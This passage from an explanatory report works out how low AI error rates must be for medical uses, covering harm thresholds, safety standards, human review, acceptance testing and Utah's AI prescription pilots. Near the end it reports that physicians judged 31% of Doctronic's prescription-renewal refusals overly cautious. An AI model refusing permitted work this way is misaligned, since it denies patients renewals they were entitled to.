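where C is the number of failure types, e is the error rate at difficult points in an answer, and ε is the target. With 17 types, a fivefold reduction takes 10 fixes. A fiftyfold reduction takes all 17, and each fix must eliminate its type completely. Repairs in defence programmes removed 70% of a failure mode's rate on average. At that effectiveness, fixing all 17 types would reduce errors only about threefold.

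Some fixes eliminate a type of error completely. For example, software can prevent a model from producing badly formatted output by allowing only valid symbols at each step. False statements are harder to rule out, and a short list of categories can understate how many are possible, since a single category such as "wrong date" includes every incorrect date a model could give.

Retrieval could in principle fix that category in one step, if the domain has a reliable set of documents. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a system, Acurai, that reportedly removed every hallucination on one retrieval test, but they treat the result as specific to that test. They also warn that fixes chosen for one domain will cover the next one less well. A hospital that adds a specialty or changes its drug list may see types of failure that were absent when its error rate levelled off.

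## How low must the error rate be for high-stakes use?

A plateau in the error rate matters only if it lies above the deployment threshold. The hospital in the first example wanted a system that gets at most 0.1% of its facts wrong. A hospital can derive such a limit from the amount of harm it is prepared to accept:

harm per year = uses per year × error rate × share of errors that cause harm

Solving for the error rate gives the threshold:

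threshold = acceptable harm per year / (uses per year × share of errors that cause harm)

Suppose a hospital uses speech recognition software to transcribe the 100,000 discharge letters its doctors dictate each year. Each letter contains 50 statements about a patient's treatment, or 5 million in all. If one wrong statement in 1,000 harms a patient, and the hospital will accept at most five harmed patients a year, the letters can contain at most 5,000 wrong statements a year. The threshold is therefore an error rate of 5,000/5,000,000, or 0.1%.

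The share of errors that cause harm is usually the least certain of these numbers. It depends on how often a pharmacist or family doctor notices a mistake in time, and staff may attribute harm from a wrong dose to the patient's illness. If the true share is one in 100, the threshold drops to 0.01%.

An average error rate also doesn't show where the errors fall. Suppose that all the harm comes from the five statements about drugs in each letter, and that one in 100 errors in those statements harms a patient. Two programs with the same overall error rate can then do very different amounts of harm, depending on how many of their errors are about drugs.

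| Program | Drug statements wrong | Other statements wrong | Overall error rate | Patients harmed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors spread evenly | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5 |
| Errors concentrated in drug names | 0.5% | 0.056% | 0.1% | 25 |

The hospital therefore needs a separate threshold for drug statements. It may also want one for each severity of harm, since an error that causes a rash is more acceptable than one that causes a death.

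Aviation's target of one failure in a billion flight hours came from similar reasoning. According to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, British officials who certified Concorde in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They attributed roughly a tenth of these to the aircraft's systems, or one per 10 million hours. They later assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 possible catastrophic system failures, and divided the allowed rate equally among them. One in a billion hours is therefore the limit for each kind of catastrophic failure, not for the whole aircraft.

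A hospital would also have to divide its limit of five harmed patients among its systems. If the dictation software is one of five systems with equal shares, its threshold falls from 0.1% to 0.02%.

The arithmetic can't determine how much harm is acceptable. The British officials started from the accident rate of their time. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* instead draws on the "reasonably practicable" test in safety regulation, which requires an operator to keep reducing a risk until the cost of further reduction is out of proportion to the benefit. A threshold set this way becomes stricter as better systems appear.

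### From statements to documents

A hospital may care more about how many reports contain an error than about how many statements are wrong. If each statement is wrong with probability e and errors are independent, a report with n statements contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

| Statements wrong | Errors per 1,000 reports of 50 statements | Reports with at least one error |
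|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 39% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 22% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 4.9% |
| 0.02% | 10 | 1.0% |

A supplier that advertises 99.5% accuracy per statement may therefore deliver a faulty report more than a fifth of the time. If errors cluster, fewer reports are faulty. For example, if faulty reports average five errors each, 250 errors affect only 50 reports in 1,000, or 5%. Clustering does not change the number of errors, so the harm calculation stays the same as long as each error is equally likely to do harm.

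Word error rates are harder to convert, because the harm depends on which words are wrong. Suppose a doctor dictates a 500-word letter that says "do not restart warfarin" (a blood thinner) and prescribes hydralazine for high blood pressure. The transcription software leaves out "not" and writes "hydroxyzine", an antihistamine. Its word error rate is only 0.4%, but two of the letter's 50 statements, or 4%, are now dangerously wrong. Another program leaves out 20 hesitations and gets every fact right, yet its word error rate is 4%, ten times higher.

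Accuracy figures for diagnosis can also mislead. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses a skin cancer app that advertised 99.8% accuracy. Because melanoma is rare, a program that always answers "no melanoma" could score about as well. If two people in 1,000 have the disease, such a program is right 99.8% of the time but misses every case.

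### Limits that already exist

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down an overheating chemical plant. A technical guide from the German sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs lists the standard's four safety integrity levels (SILs), which set limits on failure. These limits are expressed differently for systems that have to act at most once a year and for those used more often.

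| Level | Rare use: probability of failure each time | Frequent use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

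An AI supplier could easily pick the wrong column. Software that makes a dangerous error in one letter per 1,000 seems to meet SIL 2. But at 100 letters an hour, it makes 0.1 dangerous errors an hour, which is 10,000 times the upper limit for SIL 1. The hourly limits may be too strict for letters, since a doctor often has time to notice a mistake, whereas a failed shutdown system may cause an immediate explosion. The bands are useful for comparison, but a hospital still has to do its own harm calculation.

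The FAA limits how often aircraft failures may occur based on their severity. A failure that significantly reduces safety margins may occur at most about once in 100,000 flight hours, one that seriously injures or kills a few people once in 10 million, and one that kills many people once in a billion. The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. By the same principle, an AI system should not be able to set a lethal dose on a drug pump without an independent check, however low its error rate.

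Medical transcription has a standard closer to factual accuracy. The Association for Healthcare Documentation Integrity, an American professional body, published sample audit forms in its *Healthcare Documentation Quality Assessment and Management Best Practices* (2017). A document starts with 100 points and needs 98 to pass. It loses 3 points for each critical error, such as a wrong drug, dose or side of the body, and 1 for each noncritical error, such as a misspelling. A document can therefore pass with two misspellings but not with one wrong dose.

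Another form divides the points lost by the number of lines checked and requires 98.5% accuracy. A wrong dose loses 3 points, so a document with no other errors passes if the auditor checked at least 200 lines, because 3/200 is 1.5%. AHDI acknowledges that a critical error can pass in a long document.

AHDI's 2025 sample policy, *Healthcare Documentation Specialist Quality Review*, keeps the 3-point deduction but lets each facility set the permitted error rate. The National Court Reporters Association sets a looser standard for American court reporters, certifying those who get 95% of the words right in timed tests. That threshold applies to people seeking certification, not to trial transcripts.

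US health regulations (eCFR, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*) require a qualified human translator to review machine translations if the text is critical to a patient's rights or benefits, accuracy is essential, or the original is complex or technical. Certified Languages International's *Section 1557 Cheat Sheet* lists this as a new requirement in the 2024 rule.

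When the US health department proposed requiring human review of machine-translated critical text, it said that every study it had examined found error rates too high for actual use, according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*. Machine translation has since caught up with human translators in many language pairs, but the requirement hasn't changed because it doesn't depend on an error rate. Hospitals can therefore comply without measuring error rates, but using a more accurate system doesn't exempt them from review.

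The EU's AI Act sets no maximum error rate either. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and their suppliers to declare that level in the instructions for use. The Commission's *Recital 74* bases the level on the system's purpose and the state of the art. An error rate that is appropriate today may therefore be too high once competing systems improve.

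Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details, but most are late. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers quality management. Partly because of this delay, legislators postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for listed uses, such as law enforcement, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

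Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the accuracy standard to cover how to choose and document measurements without setting a minimum score. They argue that uniform thresholds can't work across AI's varied uses. Aviation does apply the same numerical limits to very different systems, which is possible because they limit harm rather than mistakes in a particular task.

| Text | What it sets | Status in late 2026 |
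|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Numbers for each safety level | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
| FAA guidance | Numbers for each severity of failure | Not binding; the regulation behind it uses terms such as "extremely improbable" |
| AHDI sample policy | Audits, with error limits left to each facility | Voluntary |
| US health rule | Human review of critical machine translation | Binding |
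| EU AI Act, Article 15 | A duty to reach and declare "appropriate" accuracy | Adopted, but not yet in application |

### Should a machine only have to match people?

Where software replaces people, the hospital can compare the software's error rate with theirs. Suppose typists currently get 0.15% of drug statements wrong, which harms 7.5 patients a year by the earlier calculation. Software with an error rate of 0.12% exceeds the hospital's threshold of 0.1%, but it would harm only six. Keeping the typists would therefore harm an extra 1.5 patients a year. A threshold based only on acceptable harm can increase harm when current practice doesn't meet it either.

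But people vary in accuracy. On one set of telephone calls, careful transcribers made about 40% fewer errors than a commercial contractor. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether a machine should match the average person or the best one, and whether it must do so on every measure. The kinds of error matter too. If the best English-to-German translation system of 2020 had reduced all its errors by the same factor until its total penalty points matched the human translator's, it would still have made about 60% more major errors.

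The right standard also depends on what the machine is used for. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of a melanoma detector. If it replaces yearly check-ups by a dermatologist, it would have to outperform dermatologists, but if it only supplements visits to a general practitioner, it could be less accurate and still be useful. They add that one might hold a machine to a higher standard than a person because its decisions are harder to contest or may be biased. For an entirely new service, there may be no human performance to compare it with.

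A human baseline is therefore most useful when a machine takes over an existing task. The comparison should use the same cases, count the errors that do harm, and cover the whole process, including any checks people already make. A machine that matches this baseline will not make things worse, provided it isn't used for many more cases, but the existing level of harm may still be unacceptable.

### How much human review helps

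If a reviewer catches a share c of the AI's errors, the final error rate is

final error rate = AI error rate × (1 − c)

A reviewer who catches 80% of errors reduces a 1% error rate to 0.2%. To meet the hospital's 0.1% target with that reviewer, the AI can get at most 0.5% of statements wrong. That maximum rises to 2% if the reviewer catches 95% of errors and falls to 0.2% if the reviewer catches 50%.

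Translated's error counts, given earlier, imply that a top translator's review removed 80% of the errors in its machine output and that a second review removed half of the rest. This left 10% of the original errors, whereas two reviews that each caught 80% would have left 4%. These are a company's rounded figures for linguistic errors of every kind, so reviewers might catch more or fewer of the factual ones.

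The second reviewer may have caught a smaller share of errors because the first had already removed the obvious ones, or because people pay less attention when errors are rare. The second explanation would be a serious problem, because reviewers would catch a smaller share of errors as AI improved. If a reviewer catches 80% of errors when the AI gets 1% of statements wrong, but 60% when it gets 0.5% wrong, the final error rate is 0.2% in both cases, and halving the AI's error rate has not made patients safer.

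The US aviation regulator, the FAA, does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors, so instead of relying on a numerical catch rate, it asks manufacturers to verify that a fault triggers a warning, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond in time. A wrong dose in a fluent letter triggers no warning. Software that highlights low-confidence words would come closer to meeting these conditions, but only for errors it can detect some sign of.

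Reviewing only a sample of documents does little to reduce errors. If a reviewer checks 10% of letters and catches 80% of the errors in them, the overall error rate falls only from 1% to 0.92%. Sampling mainly shows whether quality is declining. Under AHDI's example policy, auditors check all of a new transcriber's work, if staffing allows, and move to sampling once the person has proved reliable. A hospital could do the same with each new version of its software, since retraining can introduce errors that the old version did not make.

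AHDI's *Healthcare Documentation Quality Assessment and Management Best Practices* (2025) calls human oversight of speech recognition indispensable, but AHDI represents the people who do the overseeing, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The share of errors that reviewers catch in each hospital is better evidence. A hospital can estimate this share by inserting known errors into test letters and counting how many its reviewers find.

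### What abstention costs

An AI system can also reduce errors by passing difficult cases to people. The benefit depends on how well the system identifies the cases it would get wrong.

The next table assumes a system that would get 1% of cases wrong if it answered them all. The share of errors it avoids is invented, but it rises more slowly as the system abstains more, because the system abstains first on the cases it is least sure of. The last column assumes that people get wrong 0.5% of the cases passed to them.

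| Cases the AI answers | Share of its errors avoided | Error rate among its answers | Error rate over all cases, including people's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| 90% | 60% | 0.44% | 0.45% |
| 70% | 85% | 0.21% | 0.30% |
| 50% | 95% | 0.10% | 0.30% |

The system reaches a 0.1% error rate by answering only half the cases and leaving the rest to people. But patients are no safer than when it answered 70%, because those people also make mistakes. A supplier that reports only the error rate on answered cases would hide both the number of cases left to people and the errors they make.

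Measured results on hard general-knowledge questions are much worse. In the SimpleQA experiment where models abstained if their two answers disagreed, abstaining cut the share of questions Gemini 3 Pro answered from 99% to 70% and the error rate among its answers from 28% to 13%. For GPT-5, the share answered fell from 93% to 56% and the error rate from 47% to 25%. Error rates should be lower in routine clinical work than on these deliberately difficult questions. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.2's scores from late 2026 imply that it answered about 91% of the questions and got about 13% of those answers wrong.

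A hospital can combine abstention with review. In the second row of the table, the error rate over all cases is 0.45%. A reviewer who checks everything and catches 80% of the errors would reduce it to 0.09%, just below the hospital's threshold. Aviation engineers multiply failure probabilities in the same way. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden fault is present a thousandth of the time and a second failure occurs once in a million flight hours, so the two together cause a catastrophe once in a billion flight hours.

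This multiplication works only if the safeguards fail independently. When a system abstains if it is unsure, the errors that remain are ones it made confidently, and these may be the ones that look most plausible to a reviewer. If the catch rate therefore falls to 50%, the final error rate is about 0.23%, more than twice the threshold. The hospital has to measure the catch rate on the letters that remain after the AI has abstained.

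## Can testing or a forecast show that a threshold will be met?

Suppose a hospital checks 3,000 statements from its dictation software and finds no errors. The true error rate may still be above zero, because a system that rarely fails can get through a test by luck. If it gets a share p of statements wrong and errors are independent, the chance of n correct statements in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives

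p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because −ln 0.05 is about 3. This is the zero-failure rule. After n error-free trials, the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n, since a system with a higher rate would produce such a run less than 5% of the time.

| Error rate to rule out | Trials if no errors occur | Trials if one error occurs | Trials if two errors occur |
|---|---|---|---|
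| 1% | 299 | about 470 | about 630 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,000 | about 63,000 |

The hospital has to set the number of trials and permitted errors in advance. If a supplier can keep repeating the 299-trial test, a system with a 1% error rate has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

A test that allows no errors also rejects many systems that meet the threshold. A system with an error rate of 0.05%, half the hospital's 0.1% threshold, would pass the 2,995-trial test only 22% of the time. It would need an error rate of about 0.0035% to have a 90% chance of passing. A longer test that permits some errors rejects fewer of these systems. With 25,500 trials and at most 17 errors allowed, a system with a 0.05% error rate passes about 90% of the time, while one at 0.1% still passes only 5% of the time.

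The rule assumes independent trials, but 3,000 statements could come from just 60 letters. If each letter is either entirely right or entirely wrong, the hospital has run only 60 trials, and the error rate could be as high as 5%. Checking one statement from each of 3,000 letters avoids this problem. The rule also assumes that the checker notices every error. If the checker misses a fifth of them, finding no errors in 3,000 statements puts the upper limit on the error rate at 0.125% instead of 0.1%.

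### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which software from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. The software chooses from preapproved topical treatments and does not handle severe acne.

Human checks loosen in stages. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, for up to 500 patients, the software prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation to a doctor. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead describes one physician in the first stage and weekly samples in the last.

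If all of the first 100 prescriptions were right, the zero-failure rule would put the error rate below about 3%. An error-free run of 500 would put it below about 0.6%. But the company can advance without an error-free run if it has 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

Five disagreements in 100 cases are consistent with a true disagreement rate of up to about 10%. A system that physicians disagree with 8% of the time would have an 18% chance of meeting the target on 100 patients. Meeting the condition on adverse events is also weak evidence of safety. If one patient in 10,000 suffers a serious event, there is a 95% chance that none of the first 500 will.

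Such loose limits may be acceptable for acne creams, because a wrong choice rarely does serious harm, but they would be far too loose for blood thinners. Showing an error rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 reviewed prescriptions without an error. If reviewers check a 10% sample, the software would have to issue about 30,000 prescriptions to reach that number.

Agreement with physicians is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because physicians disagree with one another. In an earlier Utah pilot, software from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that reviewing physicians accepted 91% of the renewals the software recommended in the first five months. A second physician reviewed the rest, and in 97% of all cases at least one physician found the renewal appropriate. The apparent error rate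 is therefore 9% or 3%, depending on whether the second review counts. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review.

A sample's meaning also depends on what it covers. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes real-time review of Doctronic's first 250 patients, while *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, describes review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class. An error-free run of 250 shows an error rate below about 1.2%. But if those 250 cases are spread evenly over all 191 drugs in the pilot, each drug gets only one or two, too few to show much about any particular drug.

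### Rates too low to test

Such tests cannot realistically show that an aircraft meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure of a given kind per billion flight hours. By the zero-failure rule, they would need three billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They added that neither reliability growth models nor running several separately written programs side by side removes the need for excessive testing. Engineers could multiply the programs' failure probabilities if the programs failed independently, but confirming independence at such low failure rates would also take too much testing.

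Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They considered what an assessor can predict after seeing a system run for t hours without failure. If the assessor starts with no other information and treats all failure rates as equally likely, the probability that the system will run for another s hours without failure is

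t / (t + s)

The chance of another failure-free period as long as the first is therefore 50%. By the same formula, if the hospital has had 3,000 error-free letters, it has about a 3% chance that the next 100,000, a year's work, will also be error-free.

Most of the error rates discussed for AI are much higher than aviation's, so hospitals can test for them. The 1993 arguments matter when an error could kill. If a hospital will accept a lethal dose in at most one letter in ten million, it must check 30 million letters without finding one, which would take 300 years.

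### What prior evidence can add

Engineers can also use evidence from outside the test, such as a mathematical proof about part of a program or the record of similar systems. They can combine this prior evidence with test results using Bayesian statistics, but it is hard to put the prior evidence into numbers without overstating what is known.

Bishop, Littlewood and colleagues proposed a cautious method in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). The assessor states only how likely the failure rate is to be below some value, and assumes the worst about everything else. For example, an assessor may be 99% sure that a program fails at most once in 10,000 uses. In the worst case, the program always fails if the assessor is wrong, so the chance of failure on the next use is about 1%, a hundred times higher than 1 in 10,000.

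Testing soon rules out a program that always fails. The harder case is one that fails just too often. Suppose an assessor has a prior confidence of θ that the error rate is at most 0.01%, and wants 95% confidence that it is below 0.1%. The worst case puts a probability of θ on a rate of exactly 0.01% and the rest on 0.1%. After n error-free trials, the confidence that the system meets the threshold is at least

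θ × 0.9999ⁿ / (θ × 0.9999ⁿ + (1 − θ) × 0.999ⁿ)

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 0.01% | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 3,270 |
| 80% | about 1,730 |
| 90% | about 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor with weak prior evidence needs 3,270 trials, more than the 2,995 required by the zero-failure rule. Strong prior evidence greatly reduces the number of trials needed, but at 95% the assessor's conclusion comes entirely from a judgement made before the test.

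Prior evidence doesn't make testing practical in the aviation case either. An assessor who is already 90% sure that failures happen at most once in ten billion hours still needs 830 million failure-free hours, or about 95,000 years, to be 95% confident that the system meets the limit of one failure in a billion hours.

Strong prior confidence in a language model is hard to justify. Engineers can sometimes prove a small program correct, but nobody can establish from a model's weights that it gets at most one fact in 10,000 wrong. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* therefore uses a range of plausible prior beliefs and reports a range of results. In its simulations with 1,900 test items, a well-chosen prior reduced the error in the estimated reliability from 0.78 to 0.64 percentage points. With 19,000 items, the benefit almost disappeared.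 The prior helped because the researchers had centred it on the true values, which a real assessor would not know.

### Why a benchmark score is not an acceptance test

Published test scores cover thousands of questions but usually don't provide the trials that a hospital needs. Zhao explains why by distinguishing between two purposes of testing. Debug testing deliberately favours difficult cases to expose faults that developers can then repair. Acceptance testing estimates how often a system will fail in ordinary use. Zhao compares debug testing to a driving lesson, in which the instructor repeats the hardest manoeuvres, and acceptance testing to a driving test, in which the examiner judges whether the learner can drive.

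Suppose 1% of a hospital's statements involve drug names that sound alike, but half of a benchmark's statements do. The software gets 4% of these statements wrong and 0.05% of the rest. Its error rate is about 2% on the benchmark but about 0.09% in the hospital, just below the threshold. In a clinic where 10% of statements involve such names, its error rate is about 0.45%, which is above the threshold.

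An assessor who knows how common each kind of statement is in use can correct the benchmark score by reweighting the results, but only if the test includes every kind. Scores also depend on how the test questions are worded. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing the format of a prompt, without changing its meaning, altered an older model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

Utah's Doctronic pilot has produced both kinds of evidence. An outside team that tried to misuse the software found potential vulnerabilities, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. After about three months of ordinary use, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. These findings are compatible because the team was looking for weaknesses and didn't measure how often patients encounter them.

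Benchmarks can support claims about an LLM's reliability if their questions match the intended use. The paper on hierarchical imprecise probability states that benchmarks "cannot be used to make claims on LLM reliability", but its co-author Zhao now allows for such cases. The paper's model, HIP-LLM, weights each kind of task by how often users request it and estimates the chance of completing a series of future tasks without failure. The four older LLMs it evaluated had an 80–87% chance of getting the next task right. If tasks are independent, even an LLM at 87% has a 25% chance of getting ten in a row right.

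HIP-LLM also assumes that every task starts in a new chat. In a long conversation, an early mistake can cause later ones, so 2,000 responses may contain much less information than 2,000 independent trials.

An acceptance test needs a decision rule as well as the right questions. In Zhao's example, a company will accept a customer-service system only if it has 95% confidence that fewer than 2.5% of conversations contain a serious failure. The estimated rate is 1.8%, but the upper confidence limit is 2.9%, so the company does not accept the system. About 12 failures in 670 independent conversations would give these figures. If the company tested about 1,400 conversations and the failure rate stayed at 1.8%, the upper limit would fall to about 2.5%, the borderline for acceptance.

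### When a new version replaces the tested one

A test result applies to the version tested. For a language model, Zhao counts the weights, the instructions, the documents it can search and the filters on its answers as part of the version. A supplier can change any of these without changing the product's name.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) examined how far evidence about an old system can support claims about a replacement that engineers believe to be better. Confidence can fall quickly over successive updates. Suppose a hospital is 95% confident that the old version meets its threshold and 90% confident that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, the two doubts never overlap, so they add up to 15% and the hospital can be only 85% confident that the new version meets the threshold. After two more updates, each with the same 90% confidence, that figure falls to 65%. The 90%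 may also be too high, because new versions are sometimes less accurate than old ones.

Doctronic's prescription-renewal software shows how an improvement can weaken earlier evidence. Physicians judged 31% of its refusals to be overly cautious, and the company says it can tune the software to approve more renewals. But a more permissive version may wrongly approve some cases that the tested version would have passed to a doctor, so the 91% agreement rate would no longer apply.

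The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties in the acne pilot to sign a written approval for any change to the agreed proposal, which includes the safety protocol. This gives the state control over the plan, but a retrained model would need new evidence even if the plan stayed the same.

Frequent updates can make testing impossible. The hospital's doctors dictate about 1,900 letters a week. If the supplier updates the software every week, the hospital cannot collect 3,000 new letters from one version. The hospital could require the supplier to keep each version fixed until the test is complete.

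The hospital can also reuse letters that people have already checked. If the new version's transcript matches one already marked correct, nobody has to mark it again. The supplier must not have trained the software on those letters, or the test will make the new version look better than it is.

### How far apart can forecast dates be?

A forecast is about versions that do not exist yet, so it cannot provide this kind of evidence. The speech recognition record also shows how uncertain a forecast's dates can be. IBM's speech recognisers got 43% of words wrong in 1995 and, depending on the test set, 13.0%, 15.2% or 16.1% in 2004. The table shows when each curve reaches a 2% error rate for each 2004 figure.

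| Curve | Using 13.0% | Using 15.2% | Using 16.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2018 | 2021 | 2023 |
| Power law starting in 1985 | 2036 | 2051 | 2059 |
| Power law starting in 1992 | 2097 | 2171 | 2219 |
| Any curve with a floor above 2% | Never | Never | Never |

Changing the 2004 figure moves the date by five years under the exponential and by more than a century under the power law from 1992. The choice of curve matters even more, since the two curves give dates 150 years apart with the 15.2% figure.

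It is also unclear whether the exponential forecast for 2021 came true, because IBM's best system that year had an error rate of 4.3% under the original Switchboard scoring but 2.3% under the corrected scoring. A hospital that had signed a contract in 2004 based on that date could have faced a dispute over how to score hesitations and contractions.

Forecasts are more useful for planning tests. If several curves predict that next year's version will have an error rate of about 0.05%, the hospital should prepare the 25,500-trial test, because the version would probably fail the shorter one. If they predict 0.5%, preparing either test would waste money. A wrong forecast would waste some preparation, but the hospital would still decide whether to use the software by testing the version it will install.

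### When to wait, add review, narrow the task or refuse

Suppose the hospital's software gets 0.3% of statements wrong, and there is good evidence that its error floor is 0.02%, below the 0.1% threshold. If the part of the error rate above the floor halves every two years, the software will reach the threshold in about 3.6 years. The hospital can wait, or it can start now with a reviewer who catches 80% of errors, which lowers the final error rate to 0.06%. It would need full review only until a new version passes an acceptance test without the reviewer's help, and could then check just a sample.

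If the floor is 0.2%, the software will never meet the threshold on its own, however long the hospital waits. The same reviewer would still bring the final error rate below the threshold, to 0.04% once the software reaches its floor, but the hospital would have to pay for review for as long as it used the software. It should therefore compare the ongoing cost of software plus review with the cost of its typists.

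If the software's error rate has a floor of 1%, 0.2% of statements are still wrong after review, so the hospital has to narrow the task or refuse the software. Suppose a tenth of its letters come over poor telephone lines and have an error rate of 9.5%, while the rest have a rate of 0.056%, giving an average of 1%. If typists keep the telephone letters, the software can meet the threshold on the others without a reviewer. The hospital would need to test the software on those other letters alone and make sure that staff do not send it the telephone letters when the typists are busy.

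Refusing the system is right if the hospital can't separate the difficult cases, if an error would do irreversible harm before anyone could catch it, or if the threshold is too low to test and no independent safeguard exists. A forecast of rapid progress doesn't change this decision, although it may be a reason to reconsider when a new version appears.

Usually the hospital won't know the floor, because the error rate has not yet flattened. It should choose a plan that works whether the floor is above or below the threshold. Review works in both cases if the reviewers catch enough errors, and their corrections also provide data for the next test. The hospital should not dismiss its reviewers or sign a long contract just because a curve predicts that the error rate will reach the threshold in a certain year. If review cannot make the current version safe enough, the hospital should assume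 the floor is too high until a test shows otherwise.

Utah faced a similar choice in April 2026, when 11 of the 14 members of its medical licensing board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. The state refused because a physician still approved every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state also required the software to show consistent safety under this arrangement before physicians could switch to checking renewals afterwards. Seven months into the pilot, physicians were still approving every renewal.
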